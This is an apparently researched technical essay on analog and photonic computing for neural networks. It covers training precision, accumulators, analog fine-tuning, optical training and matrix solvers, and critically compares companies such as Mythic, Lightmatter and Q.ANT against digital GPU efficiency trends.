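The gradient also needs more precision than the other two products because it is a sum over many examples whose contributions mostly cancel. Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Analog Training Scale*, give the example of two contributions of +10.0 and −9.9, which add up to 0.1. A 1% error in either one is about as large as the answer. In their all-digital test with a small language model trained on Shakespeare, 8-bit weights or activations did almost no harm, but 8-bit gradients ruined the training.

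Signals also change in size as the model learns. A converter range that suits the first day of training may clip the signals or leave most of its levels unused a week later, so the range has to be adjusted continually.

### Updates smaller than one step

Suppose a memory cell can hold weights from −1 to 1 in 200 steps of 0.01. The weight is 0.37, and a training update should raise it by 0.0001. The nearest level to 0.3701 is 0.37, so the weight doesn't change. After 100 such updates the weight should be 0.38, but it is still 0.37.

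The usual fix for updates too small to write to an analog cell is to give each weight a digital accumulator that adds them up. If one pulse changes the weight by 0.01, the chip sends the cell a pulse when the total reaches 0.01, then subtracts 0.01 from the accumulator. The chip also writes to the cells far less often, which helps with cells that wear out.

For a model with 70 billion weights, 16-bit accumulators take up 140 gigabytes of memory, four times as much as the model itself at 4 bits per weight. Their energy use is less of a problem. Reading and rewriting them all takes about 9 joules at 4 picojoules per bit, or 9 microjoules per token if one update covers a million tokens.

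More energy goes to computing the gradients digitally, as Wu's group does to keep them precise. The three products each take the same number of multiplications, so a third of the arithmetic stays digital. By Amdahl's law, the energy for arithmetic could then fall by at most a factor of three, even if analog multiplication used none.

### Four ways to train

The most common approach is to train the model on GPUs, often with simulated hardware noise, and then write the finished weights to the analog chip, so the chip saves no energy during training.

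A more ambitious approach is to update the weights inside the array. The chip sends pulses for the activations along the rows and pulses for the errors along the columns, and each cell changes according to the product of the two. An array of 4,096 by 4,096 cells could update all 16.8 million weights with 8,192 signals. But in most devices, upward and downward pulses change the weight by different amounts. If an upward pulse adds 0.010 and a downward pulse removes 0.012, then 50 of each lower the weight by 0.1 instead of canceling out. The weight drifts until it reaches a value where both pulses change it by the same amount.

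Tiki-Taka, a family of algorithms that Tayfun Gokmen and Wilfried Haensch started in 2020, reduces this bias. The basic version uses two arrays. One collects gradients around its balance point, so the drift pulls its values toward zero instead of toward a wrong weight. The chip regularly transfers the result to the other array, which holds the weights. Later versions add more corrections. According to Wu and colleagues, most studies of repeated analog training still use models with at most a few million weights.

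Fine-tuning can leave the stored weights unchanged and train only a small add-on. Some physical systems can also learn without the exact backward pass used in ordinary backpropagation.

### Training a language model from scratch, in simulation

Wu's group simulated the largest of these training runs, with language models of 6.8 to 123.6 million weights. The simulated arrays used electrochemical cells, in which a voltage moves lithium ions into or out of a channel to change its conductance. The cell model was based on measurements. The arrays computed the forward and backward products, while digital logic computed the gradients and held the accumulators. The simulated chip didn't check each write, so if a pulse missed its target, the next forward pass used the wrong weight. The next gradient could then partly correct the error.

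An earlier method for mixed analog and digital training failed. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed near 10.8, about what a model would get by assigning equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens. The full new method reduced the medium-sized model's loss to 4.87, compared with 4.55 for digital training. Most of the improvement came from adjusting the converter ranges and spreading the starting weights over more of each cell's range.

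The small remaining gap in loss corresponds to a substantial difference in computation. According to the digital trend in the same study, a digital model about three quarters as large would reach the same loss of 4.87. Since larger models also train on more data, the analog run used roughly 1.8 times as much computation as a digital run would need for the same result. Analog hardware would have to reduce energy per operation by at least that factor to match the digital run's total energy use.

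Both kinds of training improved at nearly the same rate as the models grew. This is encouraging, but the trend comes from five model sizes with one run each. The simulation also used 9-bit converters at the output and 16-bit converters at the input, far more bits than the analog designs in earlier sections use. Wu and colleagues didn't count the converters' energy, and they present the work as evidence that such training can function, not that it saves energy.

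### Fine-tuning an add-on

A low-rank adapter is a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to a fixed weight matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 8 has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, 0.4% as many as the original matrix. Some designs keep the adapter on a digital processor. Li and colleagues put it on analog arrays too. This avoids a separate digital path, but the adapter must then work despite noise and coarse writing of its weights.

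In the simulations, each cell had a step of 0.02, while the learning rate, which roughly sets the size of an update, started at 0.0001. A weight would therefore need about 200 updates in the same direction to move one step. The table shows how well the adapted models answered factual questions. The F1 score measures how closely the words of an answer match those of a correct answer. All results use AdamW, a standard optimizer.

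| Simulated setup | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No input noise or rounding, with accumulators | 48.5 | 28.2 |
| Noisy inputs, with accumulators | 31.5 | 16.5 |
| Noisy inputs, with accumulators and rescaled inputs | 43.9 | 23.7 |
| Noisy inputs, with rescaled inputs only | 30.3 | 9.0 |

Without accumulators, the smaller model gave no exactly correct answers. Rescaling prevents a few very large inputs from setting the converter's range and leaving only coarse steps for the rest. For the fixed weights, the software shrinks the large inputs and enlarges the matching weights to compensate. For the adapter, it sends the eight most troublesome inputs through a separate analog path that the simulation treats as free of conversion error, an optimistic assumption.

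In the 8-billion-weight model, only the attention matrices in the first six of 32 layers, about 3% of the weights, ran on simulated analog arrays. In the smaller model, the attention matrices in all 16 layers did. Nobody has yet reported this experiment on a chip, and the study did not measure energy or delay.

### Training with light

Photonic hardware has trained small networks in the laboratory. In *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate*, Lin, Shastri and colleagues (2024) sent a laser beam through two fast modulators in a row. One set the brightness according to an activation and the other according to a weight, and a detector added up the light over time. The device performed 120 billion operations per second and could add up 131,072 products before a single conversion.

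After training on 2,000 images of handwritten digits, a network running on the chip recognized 91.8% of 500 test images, compared with 92% for the same network on an ordinary processor. The network adapted to the chip's flaws because they were present during training.

But the chip did only the forward products. A computer handled the backward pass, the gradients and the functions between layers, so light did at most a third of the training arithmetic. The computer also stored the weights and streamed them into the modulator at 60 billion weights per second. This avoids losing updates that are too small for a coarse memory cell to record, but the weights still have to be moved. The reported precision of 6.04 bits is based on the error relative to the full output range. The effective-bits formula used earlier, which compares the error with the typical signal size, would give about 4.3 bits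 if the outputs were evenly spread.

#### Learning without ordinary backpropagation

Backpropagation needs an accurate description of how each layer responds to small changes, which is hard to get for physical hardware because each device behaves slightly differently. The simplest alternative is to change one weight slightly, run the network again and see whether the result improves. Doing this for a billion weights takes about a billion forward passes per update, while backpropagation takes about as much computation as three forward passes.

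Direct feedback alignment is a more practical training method. It multiplies the error at the network's output by a fixed random matrix for each layer and uses the result in place of the true backward signal. Over time, the forward weights adjust so that this random feedback becomes useful. The method suits optics unusually well because the random matrices never have to be rewritten. *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* (2024) applied it to language models with more than a billion weights, using an optical unit that performs up to 1,500 trillion operations per second on less than 30 watts. That is at least 50 TOPS/W at the stated peak, but only for fixed random matrices. The forward pass and the gradients were still computed digitally. If the random products replace at most a third of the arithmetic, training would become at most 1.5 times as fast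 or energy-efficient, even if those products took no time or energy.

Other methods use the physics of the device more directly. Researchers at Tsinghua University replaced the backward pass with a second forward pass, which works because light follows the same path in both directions. *Backpropagation-free training of deep physical neural networks* (2023) trained each layer locally, without a detailed model of the hardware, and tested this on vowels and images. *Training deep physical neural networks with local physical information bottleneck* (2026) continues this work, using memory chips and optical systems.

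*Scalable physical deep learning using optical dynamics with state-skipping training*, by Zhang, Nakajima and colleagues at the University of Tokyo and the Japanese company NTT, describes a method that simplifies the feedback further. A signal circulates several times through a loop of optics and electronics, and the training method skips the states in between, so the hardware doesn't have to record them. In simulation, the method reached about 98% accuracy on handwritten digits but only 54.85% on the CIFAR-10 photographs with a basic three-layer network. One test on the physical system used 12,000 training images and trained only the output layer, which is much easier than training the whole network. These experiments are still very far from training a language model.

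### Solving equations instead of multiplying

Some analog chips solve matrix equations, a task that news reports often confuse with matrix multiplication. A multiplier computes the product of a matrix and a vector, while a solver takes the matrix and the product and finds the vector. In the earlier example layer, whose weights are 2 and −1 in one row and 0 and 3 in the other, a multiplier turns 4 and 5 into 3 and 15, and a solver recovers 4 and 5 from 3 and 15.

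The circuit uses feedback to solve a matrix equation. Amplifiers adjust the voltages on a resistive memory array until its currents balance the input currents, and the resulting voltages are the answer. This takes one step regardless of the number of unknowns, but the answer is rough. In one test in *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the average error was 18.6%.

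The Peking University group fixes this by repetition. A second set of arrays multiplies the rough answer by a precise, bit-sliced copy of the matrix, which shows how far off the answer is, and the solver then finds a correction. If each round leaves 18.6% of the previous error, three rounds reduce the error to about 0.6% of its original size. A test on a 4 by 4 matrix gained about 3 bits of precision per round and reached 24 bits after nine rounds. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, a 2026 review, adds that the solver can use low-precision converters because its answer is only approximate. Zhong Sun, who led the Peking University work, co-wrote the review's section on this subject.

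The researchers inverted a 16 by 16 matrix with 24-bit precision, working in 4 by 4 blocks. The solver was on a circuit board with separate amplifiers, and a personal computer controlled it. The solver settled in about 120 nanoseconds.

Peking University's *China's analogue AI chip could work 1,000 times faster than Nvidia GPU* (2025) repeats a much larger claim, though it mentions that this depends on future improvements. The original paper compares the solver with a single GPU core, and an Nvidia H100 has more than 14,000. A solver 1,000 times faster than one core would therefore still be much slower than the whole chip if the GPU could keep its cores busy. The energy comparison doesn't have this flaw. For 128 by 128 matrices, Zuo and colleagues project that the solver would be 3 to 5 times as energy-efficient as digital processors at the measured circuit speeds, and nearly 100 times as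 efficient with larger arrays and faster amplifiers.

#### What a solver could do for training

Ordinary training follows the gradient. Second-order training also uses how quickly the gradient changes in each direction, so it can take longer steps where the slope is steadier. This can reduce the number of steps, but each step requires solving a matrix equation. The full matrix for a model with a million weights would have a trillion entries, so practical methods work with smaller matrices for each layer.

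A matrix 4,096 wide is large for an analog solver. By the formulas of Zuo and colleagues, splitting it into blocks 32 wide takes 2,187 solving operations and about 45,000 multiplications. The block method lets the solver handle large matrices, but it loses much of the advantage of solving in one step.

Anatrix, a Chinese company commercializing this research, has put the solver on one chip, the AX100. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese newspaper, reported in November 2026 that the chip solves an equation in under 100 nanoseconds at about 80 milliwatts in the company's tests. That comes to at most about 8 nanojoules per solution, although the report doesn't give the size of the matrix.

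The company also tried second-order training on two networks with 2.93 and 2.72 million weights, and says the cost of updates fell by 92% and 56%. Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world's first fully integrated analog chip* (2026) attributes these savings to "the method tested with the chip". Neither report names the baseline or separates the effect of the chip from that of the training method, which could also save work on a GPU. The percentages cover only the updates. The time and power for one solution are therefore the only clear measurements of the chip itself.

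### How much computing only runs models

Hardware that cannot train models could still supply frontier compute by running finished ones. The leading developers don't publish a full breakdown of their compute between training and inference, but operation counts give a rough idea. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token and inference about two, so a model's inference compute equals its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens that then processed a trillion a day would reach that point in 60 days. Experiments and unreleased models add to the compute used for training. Inference is probably a large share of the total and may well be more than half, but these calculations can't establish the figure.

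Training now includes a good deal of inference. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer trains the model on the results. If every answer is used once, generating them takes two of every eight operations, or 25%. If the developer discards half the answers, the share rises to 40%. Generation takes an even larger share of machine time, because it uses a GPU less efficiently than training does. If a GPU reaches 10% of its peak when generating and 40% when training, generation takes 57% of the time, even if no answer is discarded.

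Inference hardware could generate these answers, but only if it can accept new weights as the model learns. IBM's phase-change chip would need about 14 seconds to rewrite all its devices, which is tolerable if updates are minutes apart. The hour estimated earlier for writing 64 million resistive cells would be too long. Training only a low-rank adapter would avoid most of the rewriting. Noise would also make the model that generates the answers slightly different from the one being trained. The developer could correct for this by running the answers through the digital model, which would take another two operations per weight for each token.

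## The companies: products promised, products delivered and changes of direction

Companies have tried to sell analog and optical hardware for neural networks since the late 1980s. Almost all set out to sell hardware that multiplies faster or more efficiently, and several now sell something else.

### The first wave

In 1985, Nabil Farhat, Demetri Psaltis and colleagues built an optical memory with 32 artificial neurons. Light from a row of LEDs passed through a mask that held the weights and fell on a row of detectors. The machine could complete a stored pattern from a damaged copy. Other groups built similar systems, but the panels that set the weights were slow, and a digital computer could handle the same small tasks. Interest in neural networks faded in the 1990s, so even a good optical machine would have had few uses.

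Intel released an analog chip, the ETANN, in 1989, with 64 neurons and 10,240 weights stored in cells much like those of flash memory. Its precision was low, and users had to write the weights slowly and correct them while the chip ran. Intel's next neural network chip, developed with the company Nestor, was digital.

In 2003, the Israeli company Lenslet announced an optical processor called EnLight256. It sent the light of 256 lasers through a panel of 256 by 256 modulators 125 million times a second, or about 8 trillion MACs per second. Lenslet intended it for signal processing, for example in radar. EnLight256 did one operation very fast, but buyers would have had to rebuild their systems around it. That probably made it hard to sell against digital signal processors, which improved every year, and Lenslet closed a few years after the launch.

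### Mythic

Mythic, an American company founded in 2012, returned to storing weights in flash memory. It unveiled its first chip, the M1108, in November 2020. The company's announcement, published in Vision Systems Design as *Mythic Launches industry-first AI analog matrix processor*, describes 108 tiles, each with a flash array and its converters. Each tile also had a small digital processor, a vector unit, SRAM and a network router, so much of the chip was ordinary digital logic.

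Six months later, customers were testing samples, but Mythic had not reported any sales revenue, according to AIwire (2021). A Mythic executive said interest was coming from video surveillance, industry, drones, and augmented and virtual reality. Mythic raised $70 million that month, bringing its total to $165.2 million. One purpose of the money was to speed up progress toward mass production, according to Vision Systems Design's *Mythic Raises $70 Million in Series C Funding* (2021).

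It lasted about 18 months. In November 2022, Mythic's head of engineering, Ty Garibay, wrote that the company "ran out of runway with the investors before we could get to revenue" (Manners, 2022, *Mythic strapped for cash*).

Investors revived the company in March 2023 with $13 million, and *Mythic revived* (2023) puts the total raised by then at $178 million. Dave Fick, a co-founder who had just become chief executive, said in Mythic's announcement that demand for the M1076, another first-generation chip, had already been strong. That is hard to reconcile with Garibay's statement, unless "demand" meant interest from companies that never placed large orders. The new money was for a successor for use in robots, security cameras, drones and headsets. According to Design & Reuse's *Mythic Raises $13 Million*, Mythic expected this M2000 series to near production in 2024.

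Taner Ozcelik, who had worked at Nvidia, became Mythic's chief executive in June 2024. In December 2025, Mythic (2025) announced a further $125 million in funding in a round led by the investment firm DCVC, and said its processors would serve data centers as well as edge devices, which run AI themselves. Peddie, in *AI processor start-ups, the money continues to flow in*, describes this as a reset of strategy after 2022.

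In March 2026, Mythic chose memory cells from a subsidiary of the chip maker Microchip for its next generation of chips, which were therefore still some way from being a product. By then, either the M2000 was more than a year late or Mythic had dropped it for a different design.

#### The 100-fold claim and the 120 TOPS/W target

Microchip's *Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from Silicon Storage Technology* (2026) gives the efficiency of Mythic's processor as 120 TOPS/W. The figure is for chips that Mythic had not yet released, so it is best read as a target. It is about 12 times the efficiency of IBM's phase-change chip in its fast mode and 43 times the H200's peak efficiency without sparsity.

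Mythic claims more broadly that its processors are 100 times as energy-efficient as GPUs. SiliconANGLE (2025) repeats this as performance per watt compared with "traditional graphics cards", without naming one. If the claim is based on the 120 TOPS/W target, it assumes a GPU that reaches only 1.2 TOPS/W. That is less than half of the H200's 8-bit peak, though GPUs in real use often fall well short of their peak. The analog chip would too, so a fair comparison would run the same model on both.

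DCVC's *Mythic raises $125M to break through AI's power wall* says each of Mythic's first-generation chips had almost 20,000 ADCs and a speed of 25 TOPS. Matching the peak speed of one H200, a data center GPU, would take about 80 of these chips, with about 1.6 million ADCs in total.

### EnCharge and TetraMem

EnCharge, the company behind the capacitor arrays described earlier, announced its first product, the EN100, in May 2025. EnCharge rates the laptop version at 200 TOPS and 8.25 watts, or about 24 TOPS/W. That is nearly nine times the H200's peak efficiency, but only about a sixth of the 150 TOPS/W that EnCharge gives for its arrays. Efficiency normally drops by about this much between an array and a complete product.

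Laptops suit this hardware better than data centers do. According to EnCharge, the larger version, a workstation card, has a memory bandwidth of 272 gigabytes per second. A language model with 8 billion weights takes up 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, and the card must read all the weights to produce each token. It could therefore produce at most 68 tokens per second for one user, however fast its arrays were. That is faster than a person can read, so the limit hardly matters on a personal computer. In a data center, a GPU with nearly 18 times the bandwidth would serve many people at once.

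When EnCharge announced the EN100, it opened the chip to early-access partners, a step before general sale. TetraMem has only recently sent its MLX300 for manufacture, and that chip isn't aimed at data centers either. So neither company has yet shown whether analog hardware can sell there.

### Lightmatter

Three researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded Lightmatter in 2017 to compute with light. In 2020 the company presented Envise, a photonic accelerator for AI. A year later it introduced Passage, which uses light to carry data between digital chips.

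Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* describes the company's work since then as solving the interconnect problem first and transforming computation afterward. This is the company's own later account, and it makes the change look planned from the beginning. By 2024, Lightmatter had raised $850 million at a valuation of $4.4 billion, and its manufacturing partnerships were for interconnect.

Lightmatter did not drop its processor and published the results in *Nature* in April 2025. In the foreword to the accompanying post, however, the company says that today's problem is connecting millions of chips and that it is "fully committed" to that problem. Harris explains later in the post that memory access and data movement use at least as much energy and time as computation, and that Passage reduces the energy needed to move data.

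Harris also writes that the processor is more than a laboratory prototype. The hardware in the post partly supports this, since it includes a rack of eight servers, each with room for eight photonic processors. A full rack of 64 processors would perform about 4,200 trillion operations per second, slightly more than two H200s at their 8-bit peak without sparsity. The processors alone would draw 5.1 kilowatts, compared with 1.4 kilowatts for the two GPUs, so a customer with an ordinary AI workload would have had little reason to buy the rack.

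Lightmatter's roadmap puts optical links into production use in 2026 and into the same package as the processors in 2027. Envise returns only in the last entry, "2030+", as part of a complete photonic system. The product would then arrive at least ten years after Envise was first presented.

#### Envise on the company's website

The same web page gives Envise an efficiency of 262 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W). Dividing the processor's published speed by its published power gives 0.82 TOPS/W, about 1/320 of that. The 262 figure is exactly four times the published speed of 65.5 trillion operations per second, so it may be a projected speed labeled with the wrong unit.

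The page also lists a delay of 200 picoseconds for each matrix-vector product. Light moving at about 0.4 times its speed in a vacuum travels 2.4 centimeters in that time, almost the length of one of Lightmatter's cores. The delay therefore appears to cover only the light's trip across the chip. Converting the numbers on the way in and out takes extra time, and a new product starts only every 2,000 picoseconds at the 500 megahertz estimated earlier.

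### Other photonic companies that changed direction

Lightelligence also came out of research at MIT, and showed its PACE processor in 2021. In 2023 it introduced Photowave, a line of optical links that connect processors to memory in other machines. It has continued to publish work on optical computing, so interconnect is an addition to its original business.

In 2022, Celestial AI was raising money for its own AI accelerator, Orion, which would use light to move data. It later gave up the accelerator as its main product and offered the optical links to other chip makers. In December 2025, the chip company Marvell agreed to buy Celestial for $3.25 billion, plus up to $2.25 billion more if sales reached agreed targets. The sale is good evidence of demand for optical links but weak evidence about optical arithmetic, because Celestial had planned from the start to use light mainly for communication.

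Luminous Computing started in 2018 with plans for a photonic AI processor. When it raised $105 million in 2022, it described a supercomputer with digital processors and optical connections between them.

LightOn, a French company, built the optical unit for fixed random matrices that researchers used in the feedback-alignment experiments described earlier. The unit had a narrow market because it can't load the trained weights of a language model. LightOn then left hardware altogether to develop language models and software for businesses, and listed its shares in Paris in November 2024 as a company in that field.

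### Q.ANT

Q.ANT is the photonic computing company with the most visible installations. It began in 2018 as a spin-off from Trumpf, a German maker of machine tools and lasers, and raised €62 million in July 2025, according to *Q.ANT raises €62 M to ‘transform computing’ with photonic processing* (2025). Its chips use lithium niobate, a crystal whose optical properties respond to a voltage. Q.ANT makes them on its own pilot line in Stuttgart. Optica's *Q.ANT and IMS CHIPS Launch Production of High-Performance AI Chips* gives the line's capacity as up to 1,000 wafers a year.

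In November 2024, Q.ANT launched what it called its first commercial product, with delivery planned for February 2025 (Q.ANT, 2024). The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich installed a system in July 2025. Converge Digest's *Q.ANT’s Photonic AI Hardware Debuts in Production* reported at the time that early systems were going to selected partners. A second supercomputing center, in Jülich, followed.

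Q.ANT's first product did little that a data center needs. The test the company cited at the launch was handwritten digit recognition. It demonstrated its first complex workloads of practical relevance in June 2026, on its second-generation processor, according to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Runs Generative AI On Photonic Hardware*. The workloads were a diffusion model that generates images and a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step.

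#### What the 30-fold claim compares

Q.ANT has used similar factors in its publicity since the launch, but has changed the wording of the comparison.

Optics & Photonics News' *German Supercomputing Center Deploys World’s First Photonic AI Processor* reports still larger factors claimed by the company and adds that the processor works without producing heat. This can't be true of the whole system, because its lasers, converters and control electronics turn electricity into heat. Q.ANT (2026) gives more detail about where its figures come from, and Quantum Zeitgeist's *Q.ANT’s Photonic Chip Achieves 30× Efficiency for Matrix Operations* reports a narrower efficiency claim.

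| Date | Claimed gain | Compared with | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | at least 30 times the energy efficiency | "traditional CMOS technology" | promise at launch | Q.ANT |
| June 2025 | up to 30 times the energy efficiency | "conventional technologies" | promise | Q.ANT |
| July 2025 | up to 90 times less power per workload | conventional processors | company statement | Optics & Photonics News |
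| May 2026 | up to 30 times the energy efficiency, up to 50 times the performance | "conventional processors" | internal tests, second generation | Q.ANT |
| May 2026 | up to 100 times the performance | Q.ANT's first generation | Leibniz evaluation | Q.ANT |
| June 2026 | 30 times the energy efficiency, for matrix operations | "classical processors" | company statement | Quantum Zeitgeist |

None of these comparisons is with a named digital chip. A 30-fold gain over an ordinary central processor would be much less impressive than the same gain over an H200, which multiplies matrices far more efficiently. The only independent evaluation in the table compares Q.ANT's second processor with its first.

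The claimed gains are also hard to reconcile. Q.ANT promised a 30-fold gain in efficiency for the first generation and reported the same gain for the second, which is up to 100 times as fast as the first. If the first promise was accurate and power use stayed about the same, the second generation should be up to 3,000 times as efficient as conventional hardware. Converge Digest also reported the 50-fold performance promise in 2025, before the second generation existed. The early figures were therefore probably goals for the technology rather than measurements of the product on sale.

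At the launch, Q.ANT's chief executive, Michael Förtsch, said that photonic chips could reduce the energy for a GPT-4 query by a factor of 30. By Amdahl's law, multiplication would have to account for at least 96.7% of a query's original energy use, even if optical multiplication used no energy. The memory reads and other digital work described earlier make such a share implausible.

#### Different functions instead of faster multiplication

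Q.ANT also argues that optical elements can directly compute functions more complicated than multiplication, so a network needs fewer steps. This benefit would not depend on more efficient multiplication. The company's main example is the Kolmogorov-Arnold network, in which each connection applies an adjustable curve to its input instead of multiplying it by a weight, as an ordinary network does. In Q.ANT's simulations, such networks needed 43% fewer parameters and 46% fewer operations. That would be less than a twofold gain, and a digital chip could run the same networks.

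In a second example from the launch, Q.ANT says its approach recognized images accurately with 0.2 million operations, while a conventional network performed poorly even with 10 million. That is a 50-fold difference, the same as in the later performance claim, though the company does not connect the two. The test changes both the network and the hardware, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from light.

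Q.ANT also points out that an 8-bit digital multiplier takes 1,200 transistors, while its own processor needs one optical element. But at the densities McMahon gives for electronic and photonic chips, that element occupies about 100 square micrometers, about eight times the area of the 1,200 transistors, which occupy about 12.

#### From first customer to pilot

Q.ANT now describes its market more modestly. In May 2026 it presented its processor as a complement to GPUs for specific workloads, not a replacement. It also named its first commercial customer, 18 months after launching its first commercial product. The customer is IONOS, a European cloud company with about 6.8 million customers, and installation was planned for later that year.

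The installation was a joint pilot program, which Q.ANT and IONOS announced on November 9, 2026, according to *IONOS und Q.ANT testen photonische Prozessoren für KI-Anwendungen* (2026). Selected users get access to a photonic processor in a German data center, and Elektronikpraxis' *Q.ANT und Ionos starten Pilotprogramm für photonisches Rechnen* (2026) reports that the program should show which AI applications benefit from it. This is a sensible way to test new hardware, but it also means that Q.ANT and its first commercial customer are still looking for suitable uses two years after the launch.

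The Leibniz center is also still evaluating the hardware. Its chairman, Dieter Kranzlmüller, told Intelligent CIO Europe that the tests use real production workloads, and he called photonic co-processing promising. He did not compare the hardware with GPUs.

#### Fourier transforms in a language model

Eight days after the IONOS announcement, Q.ANT presented another processor, the NPU Gen 2+. It adds an optical element for the discrete Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence of numbers into regular waves of different frequencies. In a demonstration, the processor worked with an AMD GPU on a language model in which the transform replaced an attention layer. Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+* (2026), which carries the company's announcement, gives no accuracy, speed or energy figures for this system.

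The Fourier transform is an odd target for saving energy with optics, because digital chips already compute it efficiently. Computing a transform of 1,024 numbers directly takes about a million multiplications, but a standard algorithm, the fast Fourier transform, needs only about 5,000. An optical version still has to convert 1,024 numbers on the way in and at least as many on the way out, so each conversion replaces only two or three digital multiplications, compared with about 500 in a matrix product of the same size.

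Replacing attention with a Fourier transform also changes the model. Attention weights earlier tokens according to the text, while a Fourier transform mixes tokens the same way every time. A model might work well with a few Fourier layers, but the hardware can't speed up an existing language model without this change. Q.ANT plans to offer commercial systems with the new processor in the second half of 2027.

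### Lumai and Neurophos

Two younger companies still target language models in data centers. Lumai, a spin-off from the University of Oxford, uses lenses in free space to do multiplications, the approach McMahon considers most promising for large matrices. It raised more than $10 million in 2025, a small sum for a company that needs to develop optics, fast electronics and software together.

Neurophos, a Texas company, raised $110 million in January 2026. It is developing optical modulators that it says are about 10,000 times smaller than ordinary ones. It expects its first systems in 2028. Modulators this small would address the biggest weakness of earlier photonic cores, which is that they hold only thousands of weights. But the circuits that set and stabilize each modulator would also have to shrink, and the weights would still have to come from electronic memory. Neurophos has not yet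 published measurements of a complete processor, and they may be two years away.

### Promises and outcomes

| Product | Promise | Outcome | Market first named | Market named most recently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythic, first generation | May 2021: faster progress to mass production | out of money in November 2022, before revenue | cameras, industry, drones, headsets | edge devices and data centers |
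| Mythic M2000 | near production in 2024 | memory cells for the next generation chosen by March 2026 | robots, cameras, drones, headsets | edge devices and data centers |
| Lightmatter Envise | presented in 2020 | results published in 2025, product planned for 2030 or later | AI accelerators | optical links between chips |
| Q.ANT, first generation | delivery in February 2025 | supercomputing center installed a system in July 2025 | AI and physics simulation | co-processor for selected tasks |
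| Q.ANT at IONOS | commercial installation in 2026 | pilot for selected users in November 2026 | business customers of a cloud | the same, as a trial |

Q.ANT has come closest to delivering on schedule, but it has delivered only a few trial systems, which is much easier than supplying a product in volume. Mythic started with small devices and now also wants to sell to data centers. Lightmatter still sells to data centers but has changed its product.

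### Why the companies changed direction

Lightmatter explains its choice by the overhead of moving data, and the calculations in earlier sections support that. But this explanation leaves out that the processor was less energy-efficient than an H200 at peak and about 30 times slower. If it had been ten times as efficient, it could have sold for work that reuses each weight many times, such as processing long prompts, even with memory as the next bottleneck. The limits of the photonic hardware therefore probably mattered at least as much as memory.

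Lack of money only partly explains why companies failed to deliver products or changed direction. Mythic's first attempt ended when it ran out of money in late 2022, a bad time to look for investors, but by then it had spent ten years and most of $165 million without reaching revenue. Lightmatter had several times as much money and still put photonic computing last on its roadmap. Investors have also continued to back the field, including in recent rounds for Mythic and Neurophos. The amounts are small compared with the $28 billion that Peddie counts for all AI processor start-ups. Mythic's rounds total about $303 million, or 1% of that.

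Software is an obstacle, but there is little evidence that it decided the outcome. Q.ANT made its programming tools public only in September 2026, according to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Launches World First Open-Source SDK For Photonic Computing*, so outside developers had little chance to find uses for the hardware before then. But Lightmatter's processor ran models written in PyTorch and TensorFlow, the usual tools for neural networks, and it still did not become a product.

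Demand for optical links best explains the moves of the photonic companies in particular. A company that can make lasers, modulators and detectors for computing can use most of the same skills for links, which are technically much less demanding. A link only has to distinguish a pulse of light from no pulse. A perfect detector misses a pulse that averages 27 photons about twice in a trillion times. Eight such pulses can carry an 8-bit number with at most 216 photons, while an analog output with 8-bit precision needs 65,536. Practical receivers need far more light, but links still have a similar advantage over analog outputs, and error-correcting codes can fix the few remaining errors.

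Optical links are also easier for customers to adopt than optical processors. The customer keeps its digital processors, and its models give the same answers as before. With an optical processor, the customer has to accept noise, test every model again and perhaps retrain it, for a saving that no company has yet measured on a large language model. Marvell, an established chip maker, offered more than $3 billion for Celestial AI, which develops optical links, while no company that sells optical arithmetic has attracted a comparable price for that technology.

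## How fast digital chips are improving

An analog or optical processor has to beat the digital chips on sale when it ships, and those chips keep improving. Lightmatter presented Envise in 2020, the year Nvidia released the A100. Nvidia has since released the H100 and the B200, while Lightmatter's roadmap still puts Envise in 2030 or later.

### Energy per MAC since 2020

Nvidia rates its A100 chip at 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, without sparsity, and 400 watts, according to a talk by its chief scientist (Dally 2022, *Deep Learning Hardware*). It rates the H100 at about 2,000 trillion and 700 watts, according to a later talk (Dally 2023, *Hardware for Deep Learning*). The newer B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI computing. Epoch AI's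 *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) also gives a figure for MTIA, a chip that Meta designed for its own use.

| Chip | Year | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 2,560 fJ | 1,280 fJ | 640 fJ |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1,400 fJ | 700 fJ | – |
| Meta MTIA | by 2024 | 950 fJ | – | – |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | about 850 fJ | about 430 fJ | about 210 fJ |

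The B200 row assumes that the factor of three applies at every precision. Its 8-bit figure is close to the 4.5 TOPS/W, or 440 femtojoules per MAC, that Microsoft's researchers used for the latest GPUs. Chips released in 2026 should need even less energy. If efficiency has kept rising by 29 to 40% a year, a leading chip now uses roughly 220 to 260 femtojoules per 8-bit MAC, though this range is extrapolated rather than taken from a manufacturer's specification.

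Nvidia's own efficiency figures need the same care as those of its challengers. Dally's slides list 3.12 TOPS/W for the A100, a figure that counts skipped zeros, and 9 TOPS/W for the H100. Dividing the H100's listed rate by its listed power gives only 5.7 TOPS/W, even counting skipped zeros.

### Smaller numbers and better circuits

At a fixed precision, going from the A100 to the B200 brought a threefold gain in four years, or about 32% a year. This gain comes from smaller transistors, better circuits and better chip organization. Moving a model from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers doubles the gain to sixfold.

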